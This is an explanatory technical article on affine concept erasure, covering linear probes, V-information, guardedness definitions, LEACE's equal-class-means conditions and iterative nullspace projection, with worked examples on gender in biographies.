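# Affine concept erasure: making a concept undetectable to linear classifiers in neural representations

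## Concepts in representations and the tools for removing them

A neural network's representation of an input, written x, is the vector (list of numbers) that a chosen layer computes for that input. Later layers use it to compute an answer. Simple classifiers can often use x to predict attributes that nobody trained the network to record, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. Concept erasure edits representations to prevent such predictions. Affine concept erasure uses a function r(x) = Px + b, usually called an eraser, where the matrix P and the vector b are the same for every input. A good eraser removes all the information about the attribute that linear classifiers can use, while changing the representations as little as possible.

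The concept is the attribute to remove, and each example has a label z for it. The label can be 0 or 1 when there are two classes, and is a list of k numbers when there are k classes, with a 1 for the example's class and 0 everywhere else. Many datasets also have a task label y, which the representation should still predict after the edit. Most of the research is on text, but the method needs only vectors and labels. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies it to speech recognition, with the speaker's gender as the concept.

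### What a linear probe measures

Papers throughout this literature use the *Bias in Bios* dataset. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it from 397,340 short English biographies in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The task label is one of 28 occupations. The concept label is the person's gender, which the researchers took from the pronouns, since such biographies usually use the third person. They note that a two-valued label leaves out anyone who fits neither value.

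Deleting the words that state a person's gender from a text does not fully hide it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" from biographies, then drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that guessing would be right half the time. A logistic regression given only which words occurred in each biography still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. Some of the remaining information came from words like "husband" and "women", but so many other words correlate weakly with gender that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all. This is a reason to edit the vectors instead of the text.

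In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) passed the biographies through BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and kept one vector per biography from the last layer. A linear classifier could extract gender from these vectors too.

Such a classifier is called a probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term for a linear classifier that takes one layer's vectors as input and is trained separately from the network, which stays unchanged. For each class, the probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and adds a constant. It then converts the results into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. *LPASS* (2025) describes placing a probe after each layer of a large language model to predict a simple property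 of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

Alain and Bengio put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error in predicting the object in the picture fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, so the error fell because the later vectors arrange the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe that predicts z well on new examples therefore shows that information about z is present and linearly accessible, but not that the network uses it.

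### Why anyone would remove a concept

Fairness is the older motive for erasing concepts. In the test portion of the biographies, 14.6% of surgeons are women. De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-based occupation classifier, with names and pronouns left in, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women therefore made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified, and a recruiter who relied on it would have started from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession. One remedy is to erase gender from the representations and then train the occupation classifier on what is left. The hope is that the classifier then cannot rely on gender, but how far this holds depends on the kind of classifier.

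The other motive is to find out how a network works. A probe doesn't show whether the network uses a concept, but removing the concept can test this. For example, researchers erase part of speech from the vectors at some layer, run the rest of the network on the edited vectors, and measure how much worse it predicts words. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasoning that connects the two motives. If a network's output depends on a concept, its internal vectors must carry information about that concept, so removing the information removes the dependence. This holds only if the classifiers that fail to find the concept are expressive enough relative to the network itself, because a deep network can find a concept that a linear probe misses.

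When erasure is used for fairness, an edit that is larger than necessary lowers accuracy on the task. Such an edit can also invalidate an experiment on how a network works, because a drop in performance might come from other damage to the representation rather than from removing the concept.

### The linear algebra in two dimensions

Two coordinates are enough to show every operation an affine eraser uses, although real representations have hundreds or thousands. This example uses four invented biographies, each represented by two coordinates. The women's biographies are at (7, 5) and (3, 1), and the men's are at (5, 5) and (1, 1). The first coordinate minus the second is 2 for both women and 0 for both men, so a linear probe can classify all four correctly.

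The *mean* is the average position of the points. Here it is (4, 3) overall, (5, 3) for the women and (3, 3) for the men.

*Covariance* describes the cloud's shape. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. In the example, the variances (each coordinate's covariance with itself) are 5 and 4 and the covariance is 4, so the cloud is a long ellipse tilted along the diagonal.

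*Cross-covariance*, written Σxz, applies the same calculation to each coordinate of x paired with the label z. With women labelled 1 and men 0, Σxz is (0.5, 0), so on average only the first coordinate varies with gender. The vector Σxz points from the men's mean towards the women's.

*Whitening*, written W, is a change of coordinates that stretches and squeezes the cloud until it has variance 1 in every direction in which it varies, turning the tilted ellipse into a circle.

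The *null space* of a matrix P is the set of vectors that P sends to zero. If P flattens the plane onto a line, its null space is the direction along which it moves the points, and P removes any difference between two points along that direction. For P to make the two class means coincide in the example, its null space must contain the horizontal direction.

That requirement fixes the direction in which the points slide, but not the line they land on. An *orthogonal projection* slides them perpendicular to the line, which here means horizontally onto a vertical line. An *oblique projection* also slides them horizontally, but onto a slanted line. The slanted line can follow the tilt of the cloud, so the points move a shorter distance.

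| Biography | Original | After orthogonal projection | After oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (7, 5) | (4, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Woman | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Man | (5, 5) | (4, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Man | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Mean squared change | | 5 | 1 |

Both maps remove the difference between the women and the men. The orthogonal one also throws away everything the first coordinate recorded, while the oblique one rebuilds most of it from the second coordinate, with which it correlates. Orthogonal projection does find the nearest point on a line chosen in advance, and as Belrose and colleagues point out, earlier work on linear erasure relied on that fact. An eraser is free to choose the line. (With four tidy points the women and men end up in exactly the same places. In real data the two classes would share a mean and could still differ in shape, which a nonlinear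 classifier might detect.)

The table also includes the effect of b. A linear map Px keeps the origin fixed, so it can only flatten the data onto a line through the origin, even if the data lie elsewhere. In the oblique case, P sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which moves the overall mean from (4, 3) to (3, 3). Adding b = (1, 0) moves it back. Without b, the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1. In general, b = mean − P × mean, which keeps the mean of the data in place. Since b shifts every vector by the same amount, it doesn't affect how well a linear probe can do. It only keeps the edit small, which matters when the next layer of a network was trained on vectors in their usual region.

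### From word pairs to adversaries

The first well-known attempt at removal targeted word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. Vector arithmetic on this embedding solves analogies such as man is to king as woman is to queen, but it also produced the analogy in the paper's title. They worried about applications such as web search, where an embedding that places "computer programmer" closer to John than to Mary could rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages were otherwise identical.

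Their method starts from ten word pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and daughter/son. They took the difference between the vectors in each pair and found the direction g that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the component along g, replacing w with w − (w·g)g, and rescaled the result to length one. The subtraction is an orthogonal projection whose null space is spanned by g. A further step adjusted pairs like grandmother and grandfather so that every neutral word was equally far from both. The method did not change other words that are gendered by definition, so it needed a list of words to neutralise, whereas an eraser in the later sense applies one map to every vector.

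The weakness of this method was its choice of directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used a different embedding, in which a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After they removed ten directions defined by Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs, a linear classifier could still separate the words with 80.7% accuracy. Gender was also encoded in many other directions that would be hard to identify by choosing word pairs.

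Adversarial training was meant to find those traces automatically. It trains three parts together: an encoder that produces the representation, a classifier that predicts the task label from it, and an adversary that tries to predict the concept from it. The adversary's gradient reaches the encoder with its sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make the concept harder for the adversary to predict. If the adversary ends up no better than chance, the concept appears to be gone.

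Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether it was. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, with an adversary for the author's race, gender or age. (They inferred race from a corpus that labels tweets by dialect.) They balanced the data so that chance was 50% for every label. Then they froze each encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its output. For sentiment and race, the adversary stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The fresh classifier, with the same architecture and the same training and test examples, reached 56.0%, and on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training it reached 59.7%. The other combinations came out much the same:

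| Task | Concept | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, though very little for gender and age. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversary's signal, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the sentiment and race figure to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder no longer learned the main task. Newly trained classifiers also recovered the concepts from held-out parts of the training data, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully removed the concepts even from the examples it trained on. An adversary at chance accuracy shows only that this adversary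 failed against an encoder trained to defeat it. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score cannot be trusted and that the result has to be checked with a separately trained classifier.

The failure can be much worse than a few points. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a BERT model that was trained against a linear adversary for gender while learning to predict profession from the biographies. After training, a classifier could still predict gender from the model's vectors with 99.23% accuracy.

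Adversarial training also requires retraining the network on a main task, which makes it awkward to use on existing embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues gave both objections as reasons to leave the trained network unchanged and fit a linear map to the vectors it produces. This aim is narrower, because a linear eraser is not guaranteed to remove the nonlinear patterns that Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers could use with their hidden layer. However, the vectors no longer change in response to the classifier, and fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local optima. It then makes sense to ask whether any linear classifier can beat a constant guess, and to call the representation guarded if none can. Ravfogel and colleagues pursued that condition by repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting away the direction it used. Belrose and colleagues later computed an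 eraser directly from means and covariances.

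## What it means for a representation to be guarded

A representation is guarded against linear classifiers if none of them predicts the concept z from it better than a constant guess. "Better" can mean a lower average loss, higher accuracy, or a more reliable ranking of one class above another. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues used accuracy, calling a set of vectors guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts z more accurately than always guessing the majority label. Later definitions use expected loss, which leads to an exact condition on class means. A representation can meet that condition even if a simple linear threshold still labels most examples correctly.

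### V-information

The loss-based definition comes from information theory. The Shannon mutual information between x and z is the average reduction in uncertainty about z for someone who sees x and has unlimited computing power, so it is a poor measure of what a probe can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

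Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which restricts the predictor to a chosen family V, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor in V takes x and returns a probability for every possible label. Its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, which is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The conditional V-entropy Hᵥ(Z | X) is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can reach or approach. The V-entropy Hᵥ(Z) is the same quantity for predictors that do not receive x. V-information is the difference between them:

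Iᵥ(X → Z) = Hᵥ(Z) − Hᵥ(Z | X)

The family V must meet one requirement, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can output a set of probabilities for some input, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those same probabilities for every input. Logistic regression meets this requirement because it can set all its weights to zero and keep only the constant. The requirement ensures that receiving x never raises the lowest achievable loss, so V-information is never negative.

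The four invented biographies from the linear algebra example show both extremes of V-information. Two are of women and two of men, so without x the best prediction is 50% for each gender, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example (with logarithms in base 2). With x, a logistic regression can use the difference between the two coordinates and bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights, so the V-information is 1 bit. Either projection moves each woman's biography to the same point as a man's, so the lowest loss with x is 1 bit again and the V-information is zero.

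If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon mutual information. For logistic regression, it is a lower bound on mutual information and is usually much easier to estimate. If x and z are independent, V-information is zero for every family, but it can also be zero for a particular family when x and z are dependent.

Unlike Shannon information, V-information can also increase with further computation. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information about the sender's plans, but it increases the V-information, just as successive layers of ResNet-50 increased it for linear probes. So even if linear probes cannot use the information about a concept that remains after erasure, a later computation may convert it into a form they can use. Under some conditions, the predictions of a downstream classifier do this.

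### ε-guardedness

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues turned V-information into a definition. An eraser r ε-guards the representation X against the concept Z, with respect to the family V, if

Iᵥ(r(X) → Z) < ε

Requiring zero mutual information between the representation and the concept would stop every classifier, which is more than a method aimed at linear classifiers needs to achieve. Log-linear guardedness instead requires V-information, the information about the concept that classifiers in a family V can extract, to be less than ε. Here V consists of logistic regressions and their multiclass version, softmax regressions. With two equally common classes, V-information lies between 0 and 1 bit, so ε = 0.01 means that the best logistic regression lowers the prediction loss by less than 0.01 bits per example on average compared with ignoring the representation.

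This definition refers to the true distribution of representations and labels, which is unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore added an empirical version that uses a dataset of N examples instead. A researcher trains a logistic regression on the edited vectors and subtracts its average loss from the entropy of the label proportions. If the difference is less than ε even for the best possible fit, the eraser empirically ε-guards that dataset.

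How well the empirical figure matches the true one depends on the family and on N. Xu and colleagues proved a bound for predictors whose log-probabilities stay between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the two figures differ by no more than

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / N)

where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. For typical families R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. The bound is loose at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose a probe's probabilities stay between 5% and 95%, which makes B about 3, and a researcher has 10,000 examples and wants 90% confidence. The second term alone is then about 0.15 in natural-log units, where the largest possible V-information for two balanced classes is 0.69. Ravfogel and colleagues left precise guarantees for empirical guardedness to future work. An eraser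 can reach a V-information of exactly zero on its fitting data and still leave some on held-out data.

### Guardedness as the worst case for a predictor

ε-guardedness is tied to one loss function. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues defined guardedness for any set of losses, by asking how bad a representation could possibly be for someone trying to predict the concept. A predictor η with parameters θ takes a representation and returns one score per class. For a given loss L, the predictor's best result on a representation X is the minimum over θ of E[L(η(X; θ), Z)]. X guards Z if, for every loss in the chosen set, no other random vector X′ would make this best result any worse:

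X ∈ argmax over X′ of min over θ of E[L(η(X′; θ), Z)]

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since a predictor may approach the lowest loss without reaching it.) *Linear guardedness* means guardedness against linear predictors, η(x) = b + Wx, for every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores. The graph of a convex loss never bends downwards. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are convex, but the error rate is not.

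The maximum is the *trivially attainable loss*, which is the lowest expected loss of a constant predictor, one that returns the same scores b for every input. If X′ is the zero vector for every example, every predictor is constant on it, so the lowest achievable loss is the trivially attainable loss. No representation can make the lowest achievable loss higher, because the family contains all the constant predictors and they perform equally well on any representation. A representation is therefore guarded exactly when no predictor in the family can achieve a loss below the trivially attainable loss.

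The two definitions agree when cross-entropy is the only loss in the set. The trivially attainable loss is then Xu and colleagues' V-entropy Hᵥ(Z), and the lowest loss attainable from X is the conditional V-entropy Hᵥ(Z | X). If X is guarded, the two are equal, so their difference, the V-information, is zero and X is ε-guarded for every ε above zero.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) compares an edit only with other affine edits of the same representation, rather than with every possible random vector. The result is the same, because sending every vector to zero is an affine edit and already reaches the worst case. Singh and colleagues note that this edit guards against every concept at once but is useless, because it discards everything else in the representation.

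### Five equivalent conditions

Nobody can check every linear predictor under every convex loss. *LEACE* makes this unnecessary by proving that the following conditions are equivalent, provided that every class has non-zero probability and the representation has a finite mean:

- The representation linearly guards the concept.
- Under every convex loss, no linear predictor improves on the trivially attainable loss.
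- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every coordinate of the label, so Σxz = 0.
- Every linear predictor has the same mean score in every class.

The comparison with the zero vector connects linear guardedness to the trivially attainable loss, and the rest of the proof connects both to the class means. Below, pⱼ is the probability of class j, m is the overall mean of the representation, mⱼ is its mean within class j, and Eⱼ is an average over examples of class j.

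#### Equal means are sufficient

This direction uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. For example, squaring is convex. The average of 0² and 2² is 2, while the square of the average of 0 and 2 is 1.

Take any linear predictor η(x) = b + Wx and any convex loss L. The proof bounds the predictor's expected loss in four steps:

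| Expected loss of η | Reason |
|---|---|
| E[L(η(X), Z)] = Σⱼ pⱼ Eⱼ[L(η(X), j)] | Group the examples by class |
| ≥ Σⱼ pⱼ L(Eⱼ[η(X)], j) | Apply Jensen's inequality within each class |
| = Σⱼ pⱼ L(b + Wmⱼ, j) | η is linear, so its mean score is its score at the mean |
| = Σⱼ pⱼ L(b + Wm, j) | The class means are equal |

The last line is the expected loss of a constant predictor that always returns b + Wm. No constant predictor does better than the trivially attainable loss, so η doesn't either. Under a convex loss, replacing every example with its class mean never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then receives the same input for every example and cannot tell the classes apart.

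The argument depends on both properties. If η were nonlinear, its mean score could differ between classes whose representations have the same mean. If L were not convex, averaging the scores within a class could raise the loss.

#### Equal means are necessary

For the other direction, we only need to consider cross-entropy loss. Suppose no linear predictor improves on the best constant one, which assigns each class a probability equal to its true frequency pⱼ. This constant predictor is then optimal among linear predictors, so a small change in any of its weights leaves the expected loss unchanged to first order.

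Increasing the score for class j by a small amount changes the loss on an example at the rate qⱼ − zⱼ, where qⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and zⱼ is 1 if the example belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. The score is bⱼ + wⱼ·x, so a change in the weight vector wⱼ affects the loss at the rate (qⱼ − zⱼ)x. For the constant predictor qⱼ = pⱼ, and the first-order condition is

E[(pⱼ − Zⱼ)X] = 0

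The first part of this expectation is pⱼm. The second part, E[ZⱼX], includes only examples from class j, so it equals pⱼmⱼ. The condition therefore reduces to pⱼm = pⱼmⱼ, and dividing by pⱼ gives m = mⱼ, so every class mean equals the overall mean.

Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for a wider group of losses. These losses must have bounded derivatives. For an example outside class j, the derivative with respect to class j's score must also be non-zero and must not depend on which other class the example belongs to.

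Together, the two directions imply that if the best logistic regression on a dataset is a constant, then the class means are equal, and so no linear predictor improves on a constant under squared error, hinge loss or any other convex loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which measures leakage with a linear probe trained under a convex loss, makes the related point that the guarantee extends beyond logistic regression.

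#### Covariances and mean scores

The link to covariance takes one line. Since zⱼ is 1 for class j and 0 for the rest,

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = E[XᵢZⱼ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Zⱼ] = pⱼ(Eⱼ[Xᵢ] − E[Xᵢ])

Because pⱼ is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when class j's mean in coordinate i equals the overall mean. In the example with four biographies, half are of women, and their mean first coordinate is 5, compared with 4 overall. The formula gives 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 0.5, which matches the first entry of Σxz. Zero covariance is the most useful condition for constructing an eraser, because Σxz is a single matrix computable from labelled data.

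The mean of the score b + Wx in class j is b + Wmⱼ, where mⱼ is the mean of x in that class, so equal class means give equal mean scores. Conversely, each coordinate of x is itself a linear score, so if every linear score has the same mean in all classes, then every coordinate does too, and the class means are equal.

Belrose and colleagues call equal mean scores *statistical parity*. In fairness research, the term usually refers to equal decision rates, such as a classifier selecting the same share of women as of men. Equal mean scores do not guarantee equal selection rates.

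### A guarded representation that a threshold can still classify

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose two classes are equally common. A point from class A is at 1 with probability 0.9 and at −9 with probability 0.1. A point from class B is at −1 with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1.

The mean of class A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the mean of class B is also 0, so the representation linearly guards the class. But the rule "positive means A, negative means B" is right 90% of the time.

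| Measure | Constant guess | Best or stated linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean score of x, class A and class B | equal | 0 and 0 |
| Accuracy of a threshold at 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Ranking by x (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Share of class A and class B above 0 | equal | 90% and 10% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of class A has a higher score than a randomly chosen example of class B, with ties counting half. Here the class A example scores higher only when it is at 1 and the class B example is at −1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

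Fitting a logistic regression does not produce this rule. By symmetry, the constant term can stay at zero, so only the slope matters. A slightly positive slope improves the predictions a little for the 90% of examples near zero. The other 10% are nine times as far out and on the wrong side, so their predictions worsen by about nine times as much per example. These effects cancel to first order, but the loss rises as the slope moves away from 0. It is 1 bit at a slope of 0, about 1.02 bits at 0.1, and 1.71 bits at 1, even though all positive slopes give the same 90% accuracy. The fitted model therefore has slope 0 and predicts 50% for every example.

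*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes the general case, in which a linear score can be informative as measured by AUROC even when the class means are equal, because AUROC depends on how pairs of examples rank and not on expected loss. But a probe that minimises a strictly convex loss on the fitting data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5. In the example above, a researcher who reported that probe's accuracy or AUROC would see chance performance and miss the threshold at zero.

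Strict convexity matters because, without it, several predictors can tie for the lowest loss. The hinge loss is zero when an example is on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. In the example, its average is 1 for every slope between 0 and 1. No slope improves on the constant predictor, as the theorem requires, but a support vector machine with no penalty on its weights could return a slope of 0.5, which classifies 90% of the examples correctly. A penalty on large weights breaks the tie in favour of slope 0.

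The accuracy can be higher than 90%. If class A is at 1 with probability 0.99 and at −99 with probability 0.01, and class B is at −1 and 99 with the same probabilities, both means are still zero, but the threshold is right 99% of the time. Only perfect accuracy is impossible, because if every example of A had a positive score and every example of B a negative one, the mean scores could not be equal.

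These examples depend on a few extreme points that pull each mean towards the other class. When each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the two have the same covariance, equal means make the distributions identical, and no threshold does better than chance. How much accuracy a guarded representation still allows therefore depends on the data. The problem also arises outside erasure. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that for any non-negative loss there is a distribution on which the linear fit that minimizes the loss points almost at right angles to the best linear decision rule, even when that rule is the best possible rule of any kind.

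In *Log-linear Guardedness*, Ravfogel and colleagues recognised the gap between loss and accuracy and gave a separate definition based on accuracy. It requires that the highest accuracy of any classifier in the family exceed the accuracy of the best constant guess by less than ε. In the first one-dimensional example the difference is 0.4. They illustrate the gap with a classifier on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half, so its accuracy is perfect but its loss is close to that of guessing. This illustration needs a qualification for unrestricted logistic regression, because multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero. The V-information would then be large and the representation would not be guarded. The one-dimensional example doesn't need this qualification, because its V-information is exactly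 zero for logistic regression with weights of any size.

Linear guardedness covers expected convex losses and mean scores, but not accuracy, ranking or decisions that depend on a threshold. A hiring cut-off, for example, can treat the classes differently even when their means are equal.

The condition depends on the mean of each class as a whole, so changing how common the classes are does not affect it, and a probe gains no advantage by giving extra weight to the rarer class. Selecting examples by some other attribute can affect it. *Null It Out* points out that a dataset of several professions may be guarded for gender while gender remains predictable among the nurses.

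### Why guardedness always names a classifier family

The one-dimensional representation x takes the values 1 and −9 for class A, and −1 and 9 for class B. Each value belongs to a single class, so x determines the class. The Shannon information is therefore the full 1 bit, even though the V-information for logistic regression is 0. Whether this representation contains information about the class depends on the family of classifiers considered.

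Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended linear guardedness to polynomial predictors, which can use products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. They proved that if every class has the same moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N improves on a constant predictor under a convex loss. They also proved the converse for cross-entropy and similar losses. The first moment is the mean, and the second consists of the averages of all products of two coordinates. Linear guardedness is the case N = 1, and for N = 2 the classes must have equal covariances as well as equal means.

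In the one-dimensional example, the average of x² is 9 in both classes, so even quadratic predictors cannot improve on guessing. The average of x³ is −72 in class A and 72 in class B, a difference that a cubic predictor can exploit. For example, 25x − x³ is positive at both points of class A and negative at both points of class B, so its sign classifies every point correctly.

The strongest condition is statistical independence, which means that the whole distribution of X, not only its mean, is the same in every class of Z. No predictor of Z from X can then do better than one that ignores X, under any loss. Independence implies linear guardedness, but linear guardedness requires only equal class means, which is a much weaker condition.

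The family of predictors therefore has to match the models that will be trained on the representation. Linear guardedness is the relevant condition if these will only be linear classifiers with a convex loss, but it is too weak for a deep network.

### Continuous concepts

Some concepts, such as a person's age, are numbers rather than classes. They have no class means to compare, but their covariance with the representation is still defined. The natural probe is linear regression, which predicts the concept z from the representation x as b + w·x and minimises the average squared error.

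Xu and colleagues' definition includes this case, with V as the set of predictors that output a Gaussian distribution for z whose mean depends linearly on x and whose variance is fixed at one half. The negative log-likelihood is then the squared error plus a constant. For a single number z, V-information equals the variance of z minus the smallest mean squared error of a linear regression on x, which is R² × Var(z), where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. If ages have a variance of 100 and the best regression on x explains 30% of it, the V-information is 30.

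Under squared error, a linear regression predicts Z from X no better than a constant exactly when X and Z have zero covariance. The argument uses the same first-order condition as before. The best constant prediction is E[Z], and it is the best linear prediction only if E[(Z − E[Z])X], the covariance of X and Z, is zero. Because squared error is convex, this condition is also sufficient. The formula for the smallest edit in *LEACE* therefore works for real-valued labels, and only requires the covariance after the edit to be zero. The earlier *Null It Out* also mentions an extension to regression, in which the projection makes a regression's output zero for every input.

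The guarantee for all convex losses does not carry over. Suppose people are 10 or 20 years older or younger than average, with all four cases equally common, so that z is −2, −1, 1 or 2 in decades. Let x be the absolute value of z. The covariance of x and z is zero, so under squared error, linear regression on x does no better than a constant prediction. But suppose the aim is instead to predict the age that 90% of people fall below. The usual loss for this is convex. It is 0.9 per decade when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per decade when it is too high. The best constant prediction is 2, with an average loss of 0.2. Predicting x, which is a linear rule, has an average loss of 0.15.

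The proof with Jensen's inequality fails here because it requires the mean of x to be the same at every value of z. With class labels, zero covariance ensures this because each class has its own coordinate in the label. When z is a single number, each coordinate of x has only one covariance with it, which can be zero even though the mean of x varies with z. Treating the four ages as four classes would reveal this variation, since the mean of x at those ages is 2, 1, 1 and 2. Dividing a continuous concept into classes therefore restores the guarantee for all convex losses, but only for predicting the classes, and the eraser then has more directions to remove.

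## Removing directions found by classifiers or class means

Multiplying every representation by a matrix P also multiplies the cross-covariance by P, so a linear eraser guards a concept exactly when PΣxz = 0. For a concept with two classes, P must send the difference between the class means to zero. Researchers built several erasers before anyone proved this condition. Some take the directions to remove from a trained classifier, and others from the class means. The erasers in this section are orthogonal projections, mostly without the constant b.

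### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, needs a set of vectors, their concept labels and a number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current vectors.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the null space of the classifier's weights. With two classes there is a single weight vector w, and the projection replaces x with x − (w·x)w / (w·w).
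3. Apply the projection and start the next round with the new vectors.

After step 3 the classifier gives every vector the same score, but a new classifier may still detect the concept, so the procedure repeats. The output is one matrix P, the product of all the projections. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that weight vectors from different rounds are perpendicular, so this product is itself an orthogonal projection and removes all the weight vectors at once. Multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors, so their code keeps the directions from every round and recomputes P from all of them.

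They tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. For BERT vectors of the biographies, they trained 300 classifiers, each on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would be hard to predict within professions as well as overall. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095 (a root mean square over professions). Overall accuracy in predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

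INLP's main weakness is the number of rounds it uses. With two classes, each round removes one dimension, even if it also contains useful information. An orthogonal projection can shorten a vector but never lengthen it, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that the vectors shrink towards zero over many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues thought the rounds were necessary because they believed gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding.

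### Why one round seldom suffices

If δ is the difference between the two class means, projecting out a unit weight vector w changes this difference to δ − (w·δ)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to δ. A trained classifier's weight vector is rarely parallel to δ.

A probe fitted by least squares has weights Σxx⁻¹Σxz, where Σxx is the covariance matrix of the representation and Σxz is its cross-covariance with the concept label. Σxz is parallel to δ, the difference between the class means, but multiplying by Σxx⁻¹ changes its direction unless δ is an eigenvector of Σxx. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* uses this difference in direction to prove that INLP, with a least-squares predictor, does not in general find the smallest set of directions to remove.

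For the four invented biographies, the least-squares weights are (0.5, −0.5), so the first round projects every point onto the diagonal by replacing both coordinates with their average.

| Biography | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Woman | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Man | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Man | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
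| Women's mean minus men's | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

After round 1 the class means still differ, and a linear regression can explain about 6% of the variance in gender. The second coordinate originally had the same mean for women and men, but now its means differ. Round 2 removes the diagonal, which is the only direction left, so INLP guards gender by deleting everything. Projecting horizontally, along δ, would have guarded gender in one step and left the second coordinate unchanged.

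Because the weight vectors are perpendicular, there is a simple formula for the squared distance between the class means after n rounds:

‖δ‖² × (1 − cos²α₁ − … − cos²αₙ)

Here αᵢ is the angle between δ and the weight vector of round i. In the example both angles are 45°, so each squared cosine is one half and two rounds bring the distance to zero. If every weight vector were at about 84° to δ, each squared cosine would be about 0.01 and INLP would need about 100 rounds. Many directions perpendicular to each other can therefore each predict gender a little, even though removing δ alone would be enough.

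Support vector machines, which Ravfogel and colleagues used for most of their experiments, have the same problem for a different reason. They maximize the gap between the classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that if a gap exists, only the points on the outside of each class affect the weights. Moving the interior points changes the class means but not the weights. Projecting out the weights then guarantees only that no linear classifier is perfect, and the best one may still make very few mistakes.

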